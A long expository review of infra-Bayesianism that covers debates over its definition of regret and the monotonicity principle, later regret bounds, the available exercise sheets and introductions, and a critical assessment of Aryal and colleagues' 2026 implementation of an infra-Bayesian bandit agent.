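Other readers had doubts about the definition of regret. One found it strange to give probabilities to laws and then assume the worst within each law. One of the framework's creators answered that this directly extends a standard idea, and that their papers bound the regret against every law without using a prior. A prior is useful because complicated laws take longer to learn, and giving them less weight allows the agent more regret on them. The reader then asked what could justify such probabilities if the truth lies outside the agent's hypotheses. The creator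 suggested starting with a simplicity prior over complete descriptions of the world, which would be too hard to compute with, and replacing each description with a simpler law that leaves some details unspecified. Each law keeps the weight of the description it replaces.

Another reader had expected credal sets to enter the definition differently and proposed an alternative. Someone replied that the alternative wouldn't address non-realizability at all. The reader agreed and admitted to having forgotten the original goal.

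Measuring regret against the best policy for the actual environment would lose sight of that goal, although this benchmark looks more demanding. Suppose the law fixes every fourth bit. For any policy that doesn't randomize, some sequence obeys the law and makes every guess on a free bit wrong. The policy gets at most 1/4 of that sequence right, while someone who knew the sequence would get all of it right. Every such policy would therefore have a worst-case regret of at least 3/4, however long it had to learn. The agent could reduce this only by narrowing the law to environments that it could learn completely, which would mean assuming again that one of its complete hypotheses is true.

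### Internal and external results

Wentworth's contest asked for the major results of infra-Bayesianism, and Matolcsi wrote in his entry that he didn't really know of many. Kosoy pointed him to a summary of results and said he was being unfair to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which had produced some theorems, though no major ones.

Matolcsi answered with a comparison to complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. Cauchy's integral formula is an internal result because it matters mainly to people who already study the subject. The proof of the prime number theorem is an external result because it answered a question people had asked before the subject existed. He counted the work on learning to take one box in Newcomb's problem as external. Of the other four results on Kosoy's list, three seemed internal to him and he didn't understand the fourth. He thought people overestimated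 how many external results there were. For example, a group of young researchers had once asked him whether it was already feasible to combine competing scientific theories in a single infra-Bayesian model.

Kosoy agreed in part, but thought the distinction depended on the original problem. Her problem is to create a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to be an ingredient of that theory, so in her view its theorems are already somewhat external. She said that results about simple problems, such as choosing between levers, were useful only as toy models but might be necessary steps towards stronger bounds. She imagined a regret bound so strong that any algorithm satisfying it would probably be close to general intelligence, and asked whether Matolcsi would still call that internal.

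Her last example seems right, but nobody had proved the theorem it describes. Matolcsi's distinction is more useful to a newcomer who wants to know what the theory could do in 2023. He published a mostly critical review of the theory that February, and concluded in its companion post that the guarantees anyone could then prove were "pretty weak", though better than those of classical theory.

### The torture and the ice cream

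Matolcsi's sharpest criticism concerns the monotonicity principle, a consequence of infra-Bayesian physicalism which says that a physicalist agent can only act as if no event had negative value. He argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same conclusion if we also assume, as he and Kosoy do, that two identical copies of an experience count morally for less than twice as much as one.

In his example, an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent has no information about the insides of quarks, so it assumes the worst case, in which they already contain vast numbers of exact copies of this torture. One more copy then adds almost nothing. But the worst case contains no hidden copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, so the ice cream keeps its full value, and the agent accepts the deal.

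For instance, suppose the badness of n copies of the torture is the square root of n, and the ice cream is worth 0.001. The first copy adds 1 to the badness, but when a million copies already exist, another adds only about 0.0005, which is less than the ice cream is worth.

Kosoy replied that this requires Knightian uncertainty broad enough to allow anything to be happening somewhere. Physicalism makes that assumption because the assumption gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent refines its picture of the world. She suspects these properties matter for learning, but doesn't know whether they are necessary. An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to make the assumption. If it gives even 0.1% of its weight to a separate law under which there are no hidden copies, the torture makes its result about 0.0015 worse on average, so it refuses. Matolcsi's argument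 therefore works against an agent with no such law, but is less relevant to the framework in general.

Kosoy accepted that the monotonicity principle was a serious problem for physicalism. At times she had considered living with it, on the grounds that creating suffering uses resources that could create happiness, so such an agent might not cause much suffering. Matolcsi strongly opposed this reasoning. Kosoy stressed that she wasn't proposing to build a powerful AI on her first set of philosophical assumptions. She has also proposed a modified form of physicalism without the principle. Roughly, its hypotheses must satisfy two conditions: if the output of one program determines whether another runs, the first must run too, and logically equivalent programs must either all run or all not run.

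### Bounds that the introductions predate or omit

Learnability means that regret eventually becomes negligible, but it doesn't limit how long that takes. When Matolcsi wrote, Kosoy had regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits (problems of repeatedly choosing between levers) in a paper she hadn't yet published. Her thesis of May 2024 gives the details, so introductions written by the end of 2023 couldn't cite it.

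Kosoy proves that, for certain classes of laws in which the credal sets depend on the agent's choice in a regular way, total regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N. Ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret is 100 over 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round) and 1,000 over a million rounds (0.001 per round). Total regret grows much more slowly, roughly as a power of log N, if the best choice is clearly better than the next best.

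In one of her examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month. Two of the patient's three symptoms follow known formulas with unknown constants specific to the patient, while the third depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands. The doctor can learn the constants and plan for the worst case on the third symptom, and the √N bound applies. An ordinary stochastic bandit model would require the third symptom to have a fixed probability under each treatment.

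In 2025, Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* introduced a general measure of how hard a class of laws is to learn, the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. It measures how much regret the agent must risk from hypotheses that its actions would barely distinguish from its current estimate of the environment. The coefficient sets a limit on a hypothesis's squared distance from that estimate, and hypotheses beyond the limit count for less. At twice the limit, for example, a hypothesis can have a weight of at most 0.5, so a regret of 0.4 counts as 0.2. Kosoy said that the resulting bounds were not quite as tight as those of the classical theory they extend. The learning algorithm forms its beliefs in much the same way as logical induction, a connection that earlier introductions could not have mentioned.

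These bounds don't cover how much computation a learner needs. When a reading group asked Matolcsi about this in 2023, he doubted that the theory was very tractable and said little research had been done on the question. Kosoy and Pathak gave a partial answer in October 2026. They study laws that fix linear relations between the agent's choice and the average outcome, and leave everything else to the adversary. Their learner's regret grows roughly as √T over T rounds, and its running time grows only polynomially with T and the size of the problem. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

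They first describe a simpler learner, which shows how an agent can learn a law without ever identifying it completely. The learner repeats each choice for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. It keeps an estimate of the region of outcomes the adversary can produce, and enlarges the region whenever an average falls outside it. For each block, it makes the choice whose worst outcome within the region is best. If the adversary never uses some of its options, the learner never discovers them, but they never harm it.

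This learner's regret is at most n + T/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million rounds and blocks of 10,000, the bound is 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000, or 0.02 per round, compared with 0.001 for the better algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalizations of their setting are NP-hard, so an efficient method for any of them would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

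Gelb's third part appeared in August 2025, after the thesis and the paper with Appel, but it covers learnability without giving rates. The fourth part covers known regret bounds for decision processes in which the next state can follow any distribution in a credal set. The result on computation appeared too late to be included in the course.

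## Can a reader learn to do the mathematics from these texts?

Appel didn't think anyone would learn to use the theory just by reading posts about it. In September 2022, Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022) published *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, a problem sheet that leads readers to prove one of the main theorems for themselves. (Diffractor is Appel's forum name.)

Appel wrote the problems, modeling them on earlier exercise sheets about fixed points. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the introduction with the boxes, then added proof sketches, definitions and commentary in a project for SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Several other people tested the problems, most prominently Viktoria Malyasova.

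The theorem is the duality between sets of a-measures and rules for valuing options. The sheet proves it for inframeasures, which are infradistributions without the normalization condition. The solutions that one reader posted show the order of topics:

| Problem | What the reader has to show |
|---|---|
| 1 | A function that preserves mixtures is a linear function plus a constant |
| 2 | A continuous concave function is the lower edge of all the straight lines above it |
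| 3 | Certain limits on the function are also limits on those lines, and the reverse |
| 4 | The same holds when the input is a whole option, with a utility for each outcome |
| 5 | Linear rules for valuing options correspond to measures |
| 6 | Adding a constant of at least zero to such a rule gives an a-measure, if better payoffs never lower a value |
| 7 and a finale | Together, these results give worst-case choice over a set of a-measures |

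### Problem 3, worked through

Suppose only one outcome is possible, so an option is a single real number x, its utility. An agent values the option at f(x). The function f is concave, never falls as x rises, and never changes by more than x does (the 1-Lipschitz condition). Also, f(0) is at least 0.

The task is to show that f is the infimum of a set of lines mx + b, with m between 0 and 1 and b at least 0. An infimum is like a minimum, except that no member of the set has to reach it. Each line is an a-measure with scale m and offset b, so the task amounts to showing that the agent values every option by its worst a-measure.

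1. Pick any utility x₀ and a point just above the curve, at height f(x₀) + ε. The region on and below the curve is closed and convex, so a straight line separates it from the point. This line can't be vertical, because the region includes the spot directly below the point. It therefore lies above the whole curve, and at x₀ it is less than ε above it. Since ε can be as small as we like, the infimum at x₀ of all the lines above the curve is f(x₀). This much is Problem 2.
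2. Any line above the curve has b ≥ f(0), so b is at least 0.
3. The slope m can't be negative. A falling line would eventually drop below f(0) on the right, where the curve is at least f(0).
4. The slope can't be more than 1 either. At −x, for positive x, the curve is at least f(0) − x. A line with m above 1 has height b − mx there, which is lower once x exceeds (b − f(0))/(m − 1). If f(0) is 0.2, for example, the line 0.5 + 1.5x is too low everywhere to the left of −0.6.

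The second half of the problem is the converse, which starts with any nonempty set of lines that meet the limits on m and b. Each line is at least 0 at x = 0, never decreases, and never rises by more than x does, so the same is true of their infimum. The infimum is also concave, because each line's height halfway between x and y is the average of its heights at those two points, which is at least the average of the infimum's heights there. The same argument works for any other weighted average of x and y.

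Steps 3 and 4 use utilities far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the sheet doesn't need the sa-measures in Shimi's introduction. For example, the line 1 − 0.2x is above the curve f(x) = min{x, 0.1 + 0.5x} for every utility between 0 and 1, so in Shimi's setting it belongs to the set, as an sa-measure with a mass of −0.2. But at x = 2 the line's height is 0.6 and the curve's is 1.1, so the line is excluded once the agent has to value every real utility.

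### How readers got on

Nobody seems to have studied what readers learn from this sheet or any other introduction to the theory. The best evidence is the work that a few readers posted. The reader whose solutions give the order of topics skipped much of Problem 4 and all of Problem 7, considering them repeats of earlier arguments, and was pleased to find worst-case choice at the end.

Those solutions also contain slips that are easy to miss when working alone. In Problem 1, the reader sets out to prove that f(x) − f(0) is linear, but then writes f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), which is true of the shifted function but not of f itself. If f(x) = x + 1, for example, then f(2) is 3, while f(1) + f(1) is 4. In Problem 5, the reader looks for the condition that makes a measure a probability measure, tries the 1-Lipschitz condition, notices that it also allows the zero measure, and proposes rescaling.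 Requiring a sure utility of 1 to be worth 1 would have been enough, and the reader had written down that condition at the start.

Another commenter had seen the risk that people without a mathematical background would get hopelessly stuck, or think they had proved something when they hadn't. The commenter wanted the sheet to point them to guides on writing proofs.

Most of the corrections readers sent were small. The definition of a vector space lacked the rule a(bv) = (ab)v, and the definition of an infimum didn't make clear which sets have one. A reader also objected to the word "affine" for functions that preserve mixtures, since affine combinations usually allow any real weights that add up to 1, including negative ones. This makes no difference here because, by Problem 1, a function on a whole vector space that preserves mixtures is linear plus a constant, so it preserves the other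 combinations too.

In a comment under the 2020 introduction, written before the sheet came out, Appel said that the exercises were probably the most useful reference for someone putting together a curriculum. Appel added that they included little motivation or philosophy, much as a functional analysis textbook assumes you already want to learn the subject. They also weren't well calibrated for difficulty, and to fix that Appel needed people to work through all of them, which few had done.

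The published version does close with a brief account of how the theory might help with alignment. It also linked to a series of videos that came out three weeks later. The makers describe the videos as far less technical than the problems and suggest watching them first, because the problems can otherwise feel disconnected from alignment. Between them, they spent about 400 hours learning the theory, mainly by working through Appel's original exercises together, and another 320 or so making the videos. People can evidently learn from the exercises, but this group had Appel as a mentor.

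Appel also promised further problem sheets, and said the drafts would be released as they were if nobody polished them. In May 2026, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject still listed only Part 1. A reader who finishes Part 1 should be able to prove the duality and follow similar arguments in the technical posts, but its authors describe the theorem as "a bit distant" from much of the later work. The proofs that accompany Gelb's course are better practice for regret and learnability.

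### A version for school-level probability

*An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*, from September 2023, trains a different skill, computation. CarolusRenniusVitellius wrote it to be close to a high-school class in probability, and included simple exercises, with answers at the back, to help readers learn to do computations. An exercise of this kind might be to find what a utility of 0.4 is worth on the curve above. The two lines give 0.4 and 0.3, so the answer is 0.3. In the 2022 sheet, the reader instead has to explain why a rule of this type must come from lines at all.

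For most newcomers, calculation is probably the more useful skill to learn first. Working out what the agent does would have exposed many of the mistakes in other introductions, such as Kirchner's reading of g. But CarolusRenniusVitellius posted the text "80%-baked", with an unfinished answer sheet and a warning about mistakes and blanks. This matters more than it would in a text for mathematicians, because a beginner whose answer differs from the one given can't easily tell which is wrong. The post invited corrections, but by May 2026 it had no comments.

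### *Untangling Infrabayesianism* and its entry test

Lorxus, a mathematician, wrote *Untangling Infrabayesianism* for readers who already know some topology, linear algebra and measure theory. The 28-page PDF replaces much of the original notation and ends with a dictionary between the old notation and the new. Lorxus called it a first draft and recommended the elementary introduction to anyone who found it too hard.

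According to the post's test of readiness, readers should know the definition of the Lebesgue integral and why, roughly speaking, we can't sensibly assign a size to every set of numbers. Lorxus put the second point in technical terms, and when a reader asked what it meant, Lorxus replied with an argument that doesn't work.

It divides the numbers between 0 and 1 into classes, putting two numbers in the same class if they differ by a fraction. The classes are all alike, so they should have the same size. If that size is zero, the argument goes, the whole interval has size zero, and if it is positive, the interval has infinite size. But sizes only have to add up over countably many sets (sets that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and there are uncountably many classes. Each class can therefore have size zero without contradiction, and under ordinary length each one does.

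The standard proof takes one number from each class to make a new set, then shifts that set by every fraction between 0 and 1, wrapping round at the end of the interval. This gives countably many copies, which don't overlap and together fill the interval. If shifting a set doesn't change its size, all the copies have the same size, so the total is zero or infinite and can't be 1. The reader worked out most of this in the comments. Lorxus agreed that it seemed to work too, and suspected they had mixed up two versions of the proof.

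The reply omits the assumption about shifting, which is essential. A distribution that puts all its probability on 0.5 can assign a probability to every set: 1 if it contains 0.5, and 0 if it doesn't.

None of this affects the main ideas of infra-Bayesianism. Linear algebra is enough for the finite case that Shimi covers, so the test may turn away people who could learn much of the theory.

Several readers asked for something simpler. One, who had repeatedly given up on explanations of the theory, asked whether there was any alternative to first learning topology and measure theory in full. Another asked for a single page on what the theory is supposed to achieve, since few people would start on 12,000 words of mathematics without knowing that.

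A third reader then wrote a short pitch in the comments about someone who will bet on rain at 9 to 1, and on dry weather at 1 to 3, but won't take either side at odds in between. The first bet breaks even if the chance of rain is 10%, and the second if the chance of dry weather is 75%, so this person's credal set for rain runs from 10% to 25%. Lorxus called the pitch approximately correct as a motivation. The pitch explains credal sets well but doesn't cover updating or learning.

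Someone else strongly recommended an explanation that uses only very common words. Lorxus wasn't sure that this still made sense "now that the foundations have been changed a bunch", but offered to write a short account of the mathematical motivation, without promising when it would be ready or how good it would be. The index doesn't list such an account. *Untangling Infrabayesianism* is probably most useful now to a mathematically trained reader who wants help with the posts of 2020 and 2021.

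### The textbook

Appel planned to replace those posts with a "living textbook" that would explain everything from scratch and change with the research. In the comments on the 2020 introduction, Appel said that many of the ideas now had cleaner explanations than those in the posts. When someone preparing a curriculum asked for a public version, Appel recommended the exercises, describing them as basically the textbook's exercise section.

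Despite news of the textbook, a commenter on Demski's 2022 job advertisement who had heard people trying to learn the theory worried that Kosoy and Appel "keep overshooting in complexity". The commenter asked whether Appel was testing explanations on people with different backgrounds, and wanted a version for a five-year-old, with almost no mathematics. Another reader already understood why the theory mattered and wanted only a gentle introduction to the mathematics, so one book would have trouble serving both readers.

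The textbook doesn't seem to have come out. It isn't in the index, and Kosoy and Appel refer beginners to Gelb in the note they added to their 2020 post.

For people who want to contribute to the research, Kosoy has published a *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*. It covers much more than infra-Bayesianism, starting with books on functional analysis, probability, information theory, game theory and category theory, followed by textbooks and papers on learning theory. She hasn't read all of them in full, and often recommends only certain chapters. She uses the list with the researchers she mentors.

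Preparing a shorter route is hard even for people who want to teach the subject. *lessons from an ambitious alignment program* (December 2025) reports that writing study guides for a five-week research programme took far more reading and mathematics than the team had expected, which delayed the start. Next time, the organizer plans to begin with a simple reading list that includes Gelb's course and Appel's exercise sheet.

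## What happens when the ideas are run as a program?

Writing a program means settling points that prose can leave vague, such as what the agent stores and what it does on each turn. Aryal and colleagues presented the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent in May 2026, nearly six years after Kosoy and Appel's first post. They wrote it in SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes SPAR as a three-month remote scheme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, typically takes 5 to 20 hours a week, and requires no research experience. Fourteen participants and their mentor, Paul Rapoport, are the paper's authors.

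Their agent handles only stateless problems, in which it faces the same choice every turn, whatever it did before. The standard example is choosing which of several levers, or "arms", to pull.

### What the program stores

An infradistribution has infinitely many members, but the program stores only its corners, a finite list of a-measures. It builds every belief from three constructions. A singleton is a list with one a-measure. A classical mixture takes every possible combination of one a-measure from each hypothesis and averages each combination using the hypotheses' weights. A Knightian union combines the lists without weights.

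In the earlier rain example, which has two equally weighted ranges, the list for the classical mixture is 0.55, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.8, and the list for the union is 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In both lists, the program can drop the two middle numbers because they are mixtures of the outer two.

Averaging hypotheses can make the list of corners much longer. Ten hypotheses with two corners each have at most 20 corners in a union, but up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in a classical mixture.

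Each a-measure also contains a probability distribution over endless histories, which the program has to compress. For each arm it stores the number of pulls N, the number of rewards R, and a list of possible reward probabilities pᵢ with weights cᵢ. The probability of any particular sequence with those totals is then

Σ cᵢ · pᵢ^R · (1 − pᵢ)^(N − R).

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to an arm's reward probability being 0.3 or 0.7, and the arm has given 7 rewards in 10 pulls. The evidence favours 0.7 by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so by ordinary Bayesian learning the agent gives the next pull a 0.69 chance of a reward. An agent that uses only these two totals ignores the order of the rewards, so it couldn't tell the coin with doubling runs from a well-shuffled one.

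On each turn, the agent computes the lower expectation of each policy in a list of candidates, some of which randomize. It picks the policy with the highest lower expectation and draws an action from it. The program passes both the policy and the action to the environment, so a simulated predictor can read the policy. The agent then updates every a-measure by the rule that moves utility from excluded branches into the offset.

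### A check against Bayes

The team first tested whether the infra-Bayesian agent behaves like a Bayesian when it should. They gave it and an ordinary Bayesian agent the same grid of hypotheses about two arms, with uniform priors. The infra-Bayesian agent held all the hypotheses in one a-measure, so it took the minimum over only one value. When the runs used the same random numbers, the two agents had exactly the same regret and made the same choices in four environments with different gaps between the arms.

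This is a useful check on the learning code, but it can't reveal a mistake in the offset, because the offset cancels when there is only one a-measure.

### Two arms with unknown odds

In the next experiment, arm one pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm two with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chooses both probabilities afresh at the start of each step. The expected reward varies linearly with them, so the worst case for any policy is at one of the four corners of the allowed range:

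| Arm one's odds | Arm two's odds | Regret per step, always arm one | Regret per step, always arm two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

Arm one guarantees a reward of 0.3 per step and arm two guarantees 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm two. Regret here is the gap between the agent's reward and that of the better arm in the true environment. The worst-case regret is 0.3 per step for this agent and 0.5 for an agent that always pulls arm one.

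Each classical agent in the comparison is certain of one corner. Only the agent that believes in the third row pulls arm one. The other three pull arm two, as the infra-Bayesian does. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also recommend arm two, since the arms' average odds are 0.5 and 0.6. They argue that the ranges alone don't tell a Bayesian which prior to use. That is true, but the experiment shows only that an agent with a badly chosen prior can do worse than one that uses maximin.

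Maximin also doesn't give the lowest worst-case regret. An agent that pulls arm two with probability 5/8 and arm one otherwise has an expected regret of at most 5/8 × 0.3 = 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.1875 a step, provided the mechanism has no access to the random draw. But its guaranteed expected reward is only about 0.36 a step, compared with 0.4 for always pulling arm two. Kosoy's thesis measures regret against the best guaranteed reward. By that measure, always pulling arm two has no regret, and always pulling arm one has a regret of 0.1 a step.

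The infra-Bayesian agent stays with arm two however often arm one gives a higher reward. The team consider this correct, because an adversary might make arm one look attractive and then lower its reward when the agent chooses it. This is a good reason for caution if the adversary can respond to the current choice, but an ordinary learner can do better if the adversary has to set the odds first. Kosoy describes a branch of bandit theory in which rewards may depend on the past in any way, but not on the current choice. Algorithms for this setting collect nearly as much reward as the best single arm would have, with a shortfall that grows only as the square root of the product of the number of arms and the number of rounds.

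Suppose the odds stay at 0.7 for arm one and 0.4 for arm two for 10,000 rounds. Always pulling arm two earns about 4,000, while such an algorithm would earn about 7,000 minus a constant times √20,000 (about 141). It would also earn nearly 0.4 a round in the worst case, because arm two always pays at least 0.4 on average. An infra-Bayesian agent could also learn to use arm one if its prior included narrower hypotheses, as in the earlier example where an arm's range shrank to 0.55–0.65.

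### Where the 0.55 in Newcomb's problem comes from

In the program's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box. The agent chooses a probability p of doing so (one-boxing). A predictor with accuracy α reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. This equals p when α = 1, and 1/2 when α = 0.5, whatever p is.

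The agent always gets the contents of the opaque box, and it gets the extra dollar with probability 1 − p. Its expected reward is therefore

10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

If 20α − 11 is positive, the reward rises with p, so the agent should always take one box when α is above 11/20 = 0.55. It should always take both boxes when α is below 0.55, and every policy earns $5.50 when α is exactly 0.55. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxing earns $9 and two-boxing earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the optimal policy and earned the corresponding reward.

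The threshold depends only on the ratio of the prizes. With the more familiar prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, it would be 0.5005, so almost any predictor better than a coin toss would be enough.

The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn. It also has no Knightian uncertainty, so the worst-case rule has no effect. The program doesn't need the Nirvana trick. The agent succeeds because it evaluates whole policies and knows how the prediction depends on them. Anyone who maximized the formula above would make the same choice.

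Aryal and colleagues say in their abstract that the agent outperforms classical decision theory agents. It does outperform a causal decision theorist, who takes both boxes. But an evidential decision theorist compares 10α with 10(1 − α) + 1 and gets the same threshold for taking one box, 0.55. The team accept that such an agent also takes one box, though they argue that their agent does so for the correct reason. Rewards in this problem can't test that claim. XOR blackmail would be a better test, because the evidential agent pays and the infra-Bayesian agent refuses. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, the agent meets such problems repeatedly and learns from them, which the program doesn't implement.

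The team report that the same method also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus. In the usual story, Death predicts which of two cities you will flee to and waits for you there. Suppose you choose at random, going to Damascus with probability p, and Death knows p but not the outcome. If Death predicts each city with the probability you give it, you escape with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.5, when p is 1/2. An agent that considered only definite choices would always die, so the program must consider randomized policies too.

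### The trap bandit

The last experiment is the only one in which the agent learns while holding Knightian uncertainty. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, neither arm can give a large negative reward. In a risky world, the arm that is more likely to give 1 also has a small chance of giving −1,000.

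The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. Both Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky. The greedy one picks the arm with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts as if it were true. Regret is again measured against the best policy for the true world.

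| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.60 | 144.00 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.60 | 144.00 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.60 | 960.00 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.80 | 124.80 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.20 | 950.40 |
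| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.60 | 40.00 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.40 | 4.80 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.60 | 6.82 |

The paper doesn't give the length of a run or the chance of catastrophe, but the figures fit runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance on each pull of the trap. Someone should check this inference against the team's published code.

With a 1% chance of losing 1,000, the trap has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3. The other arm earns 0.3, so each pull of the trap adds 9.6 to the regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret therefore corresponds to one pull, and the highest figure in the table, 960, corresponds to 100. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so 40 also corresponds to 100 pulls and 39.6 to 99. The 609.6 corresponds to 63.5 pulls, which is possible if the median falls between a run with 63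 pulls and one with 64.

The catastrophe rates also fit, if they are the share of runs with at least one catastrophe. A greedy agent that is almost certain the world is safe will soon settle on the trap and keep pulling it until the first catastrophe. If each pull has a 1% chance of catastrophe, the probability of at least one within 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, close to the 65% in the table. Half of such runs should have a catastrophe by the 69th pull, which corresponds to a regret of about 662, within the team's 95% confidence interval for the median (508.8 to 739.2).

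The infra-Bayesian agent's medians of 9.6 in mostly risky worlds and 39.6 in mostly safe ones both correspond to pulling the better-paying arm once and the other arm 99 times. The worst case for either arm is that the world is risky, so the agent treats a reward as evidence that it has found the trap and switches arms. It learns which arm pays less and keeps pulling it, which is the right choice in a risky world but the wrong one on nearly every turn in a safe world.

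### How bad does the prior have to be?

The comparison between 9.6 and 609.6 depends on a prior of 1% in a setting where 99% of worlds are risky. Assuming the inferred 1% chance, a greedy Bayesian who gives probability r to the world being risky values the higher-reward arm at 0.7 − 10r, which is less than 0.3 once r is above 0.04. A greedy Bayesian who had no idea whether the world was safe and started at 50% would therefore avoid the trap, as the infra-Bayesian does. Aryal and colleagues call the 1% prior severely misspecified. The experiment shows how much harm such a mistake can do, but not that a Bayesian needs an accurate prior, since any prior comfortably above 4% would avoid the trap.

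When only 1% of worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. A median hides rare disasters, so the averages matter too. If the greedy agent pulls the trap until the first catastrophe, its expected regret in a risky world is about 609, but such worlds add only about 6 to its overall average. The infra-Bayesian agent's average is close to 39, so its caution still adds much more regret than it prevents. The team openly presents this added regret as a consequence of Knightian uncertainty.

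### Does the agent outperform?

In their title, Aryal and colleagues claim that infra-Bayesian agents outperform classical reinforcement learning in worst-case robustness. The experiments support this against Bayesian agents whose priors are badly wrong. But a greedy Bayesian agent with a correct prior matches the infra-Bayesian agent on every figure in the table in mostly risky worlds, and does far better in mostly safe worlds.

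The paper also discusses robust reinforcement learning, an older field in which an agent plans for the worst of a set of possible environments, but none of the experiments includes such an agent. It would be a more demanding comparison because, given the same ranges for the two arms, it would also pull arm two.

Infra-Bayesianism differs from simply planning for the worst mainly in its use of the offset, and none of the reported results depends on the offset. In the trap bandit, an agent that updated its safe and risky hypotheses separately and took the lower value for each arm would also avoid whichever arm seemed more rewarding, because the risky hypothesis gives the lower value for both arms until a catastrophe rules out the safe one. Kosoy and Appel's coin game would show the difference, since an agent that updates separately has no reason to follow its plan there. But the program can't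 run that game, because the agent sees the coin before it acts and the program handles only problems without such a step.

The team leave multi-step problems for later, though some of this work has begun. They also list continuous states and large sets of hypotheses as open problems, and note that their regret bounds remain linear. In a safe world, for example, the trap agent loses about 0.4 on nearly every turn, so it would lose about 400 over 1,000 turns. This is consistent with the square-root bounds in Kosoy's thesis, where regret is measured only against the guaranteed reward.

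### What a reader can try

As the meteor example showed, an agent's caution depends on whether its designer combines the possibilities into one hypothesis or gives them separate weights. Few prose introductions describe what an agent can lose through this choice. In the trap bandit's mostly safe worlds, the median regret is 39.6 when "safe" and "risky" are combined in a union, and 0.4 when each has its own accurate weight.

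The two constructions can also be nested to get behavior in between. Suppose an agent gives 97% of its weight to the world being safe and 3% to a union of safe and risky, and already knows which arm pays more. With the inferred 1% chance of catastrophe, that arm is worth 0.97 × 0.7 + 0.03 × (−9.3) = 0.4. The other arm is worth 0.3, so the agent takes the risk. If the union has 5% of the weight, the better-paying arm is worth 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × (−9.3) = 0.2, so the agent chooses the other arm.
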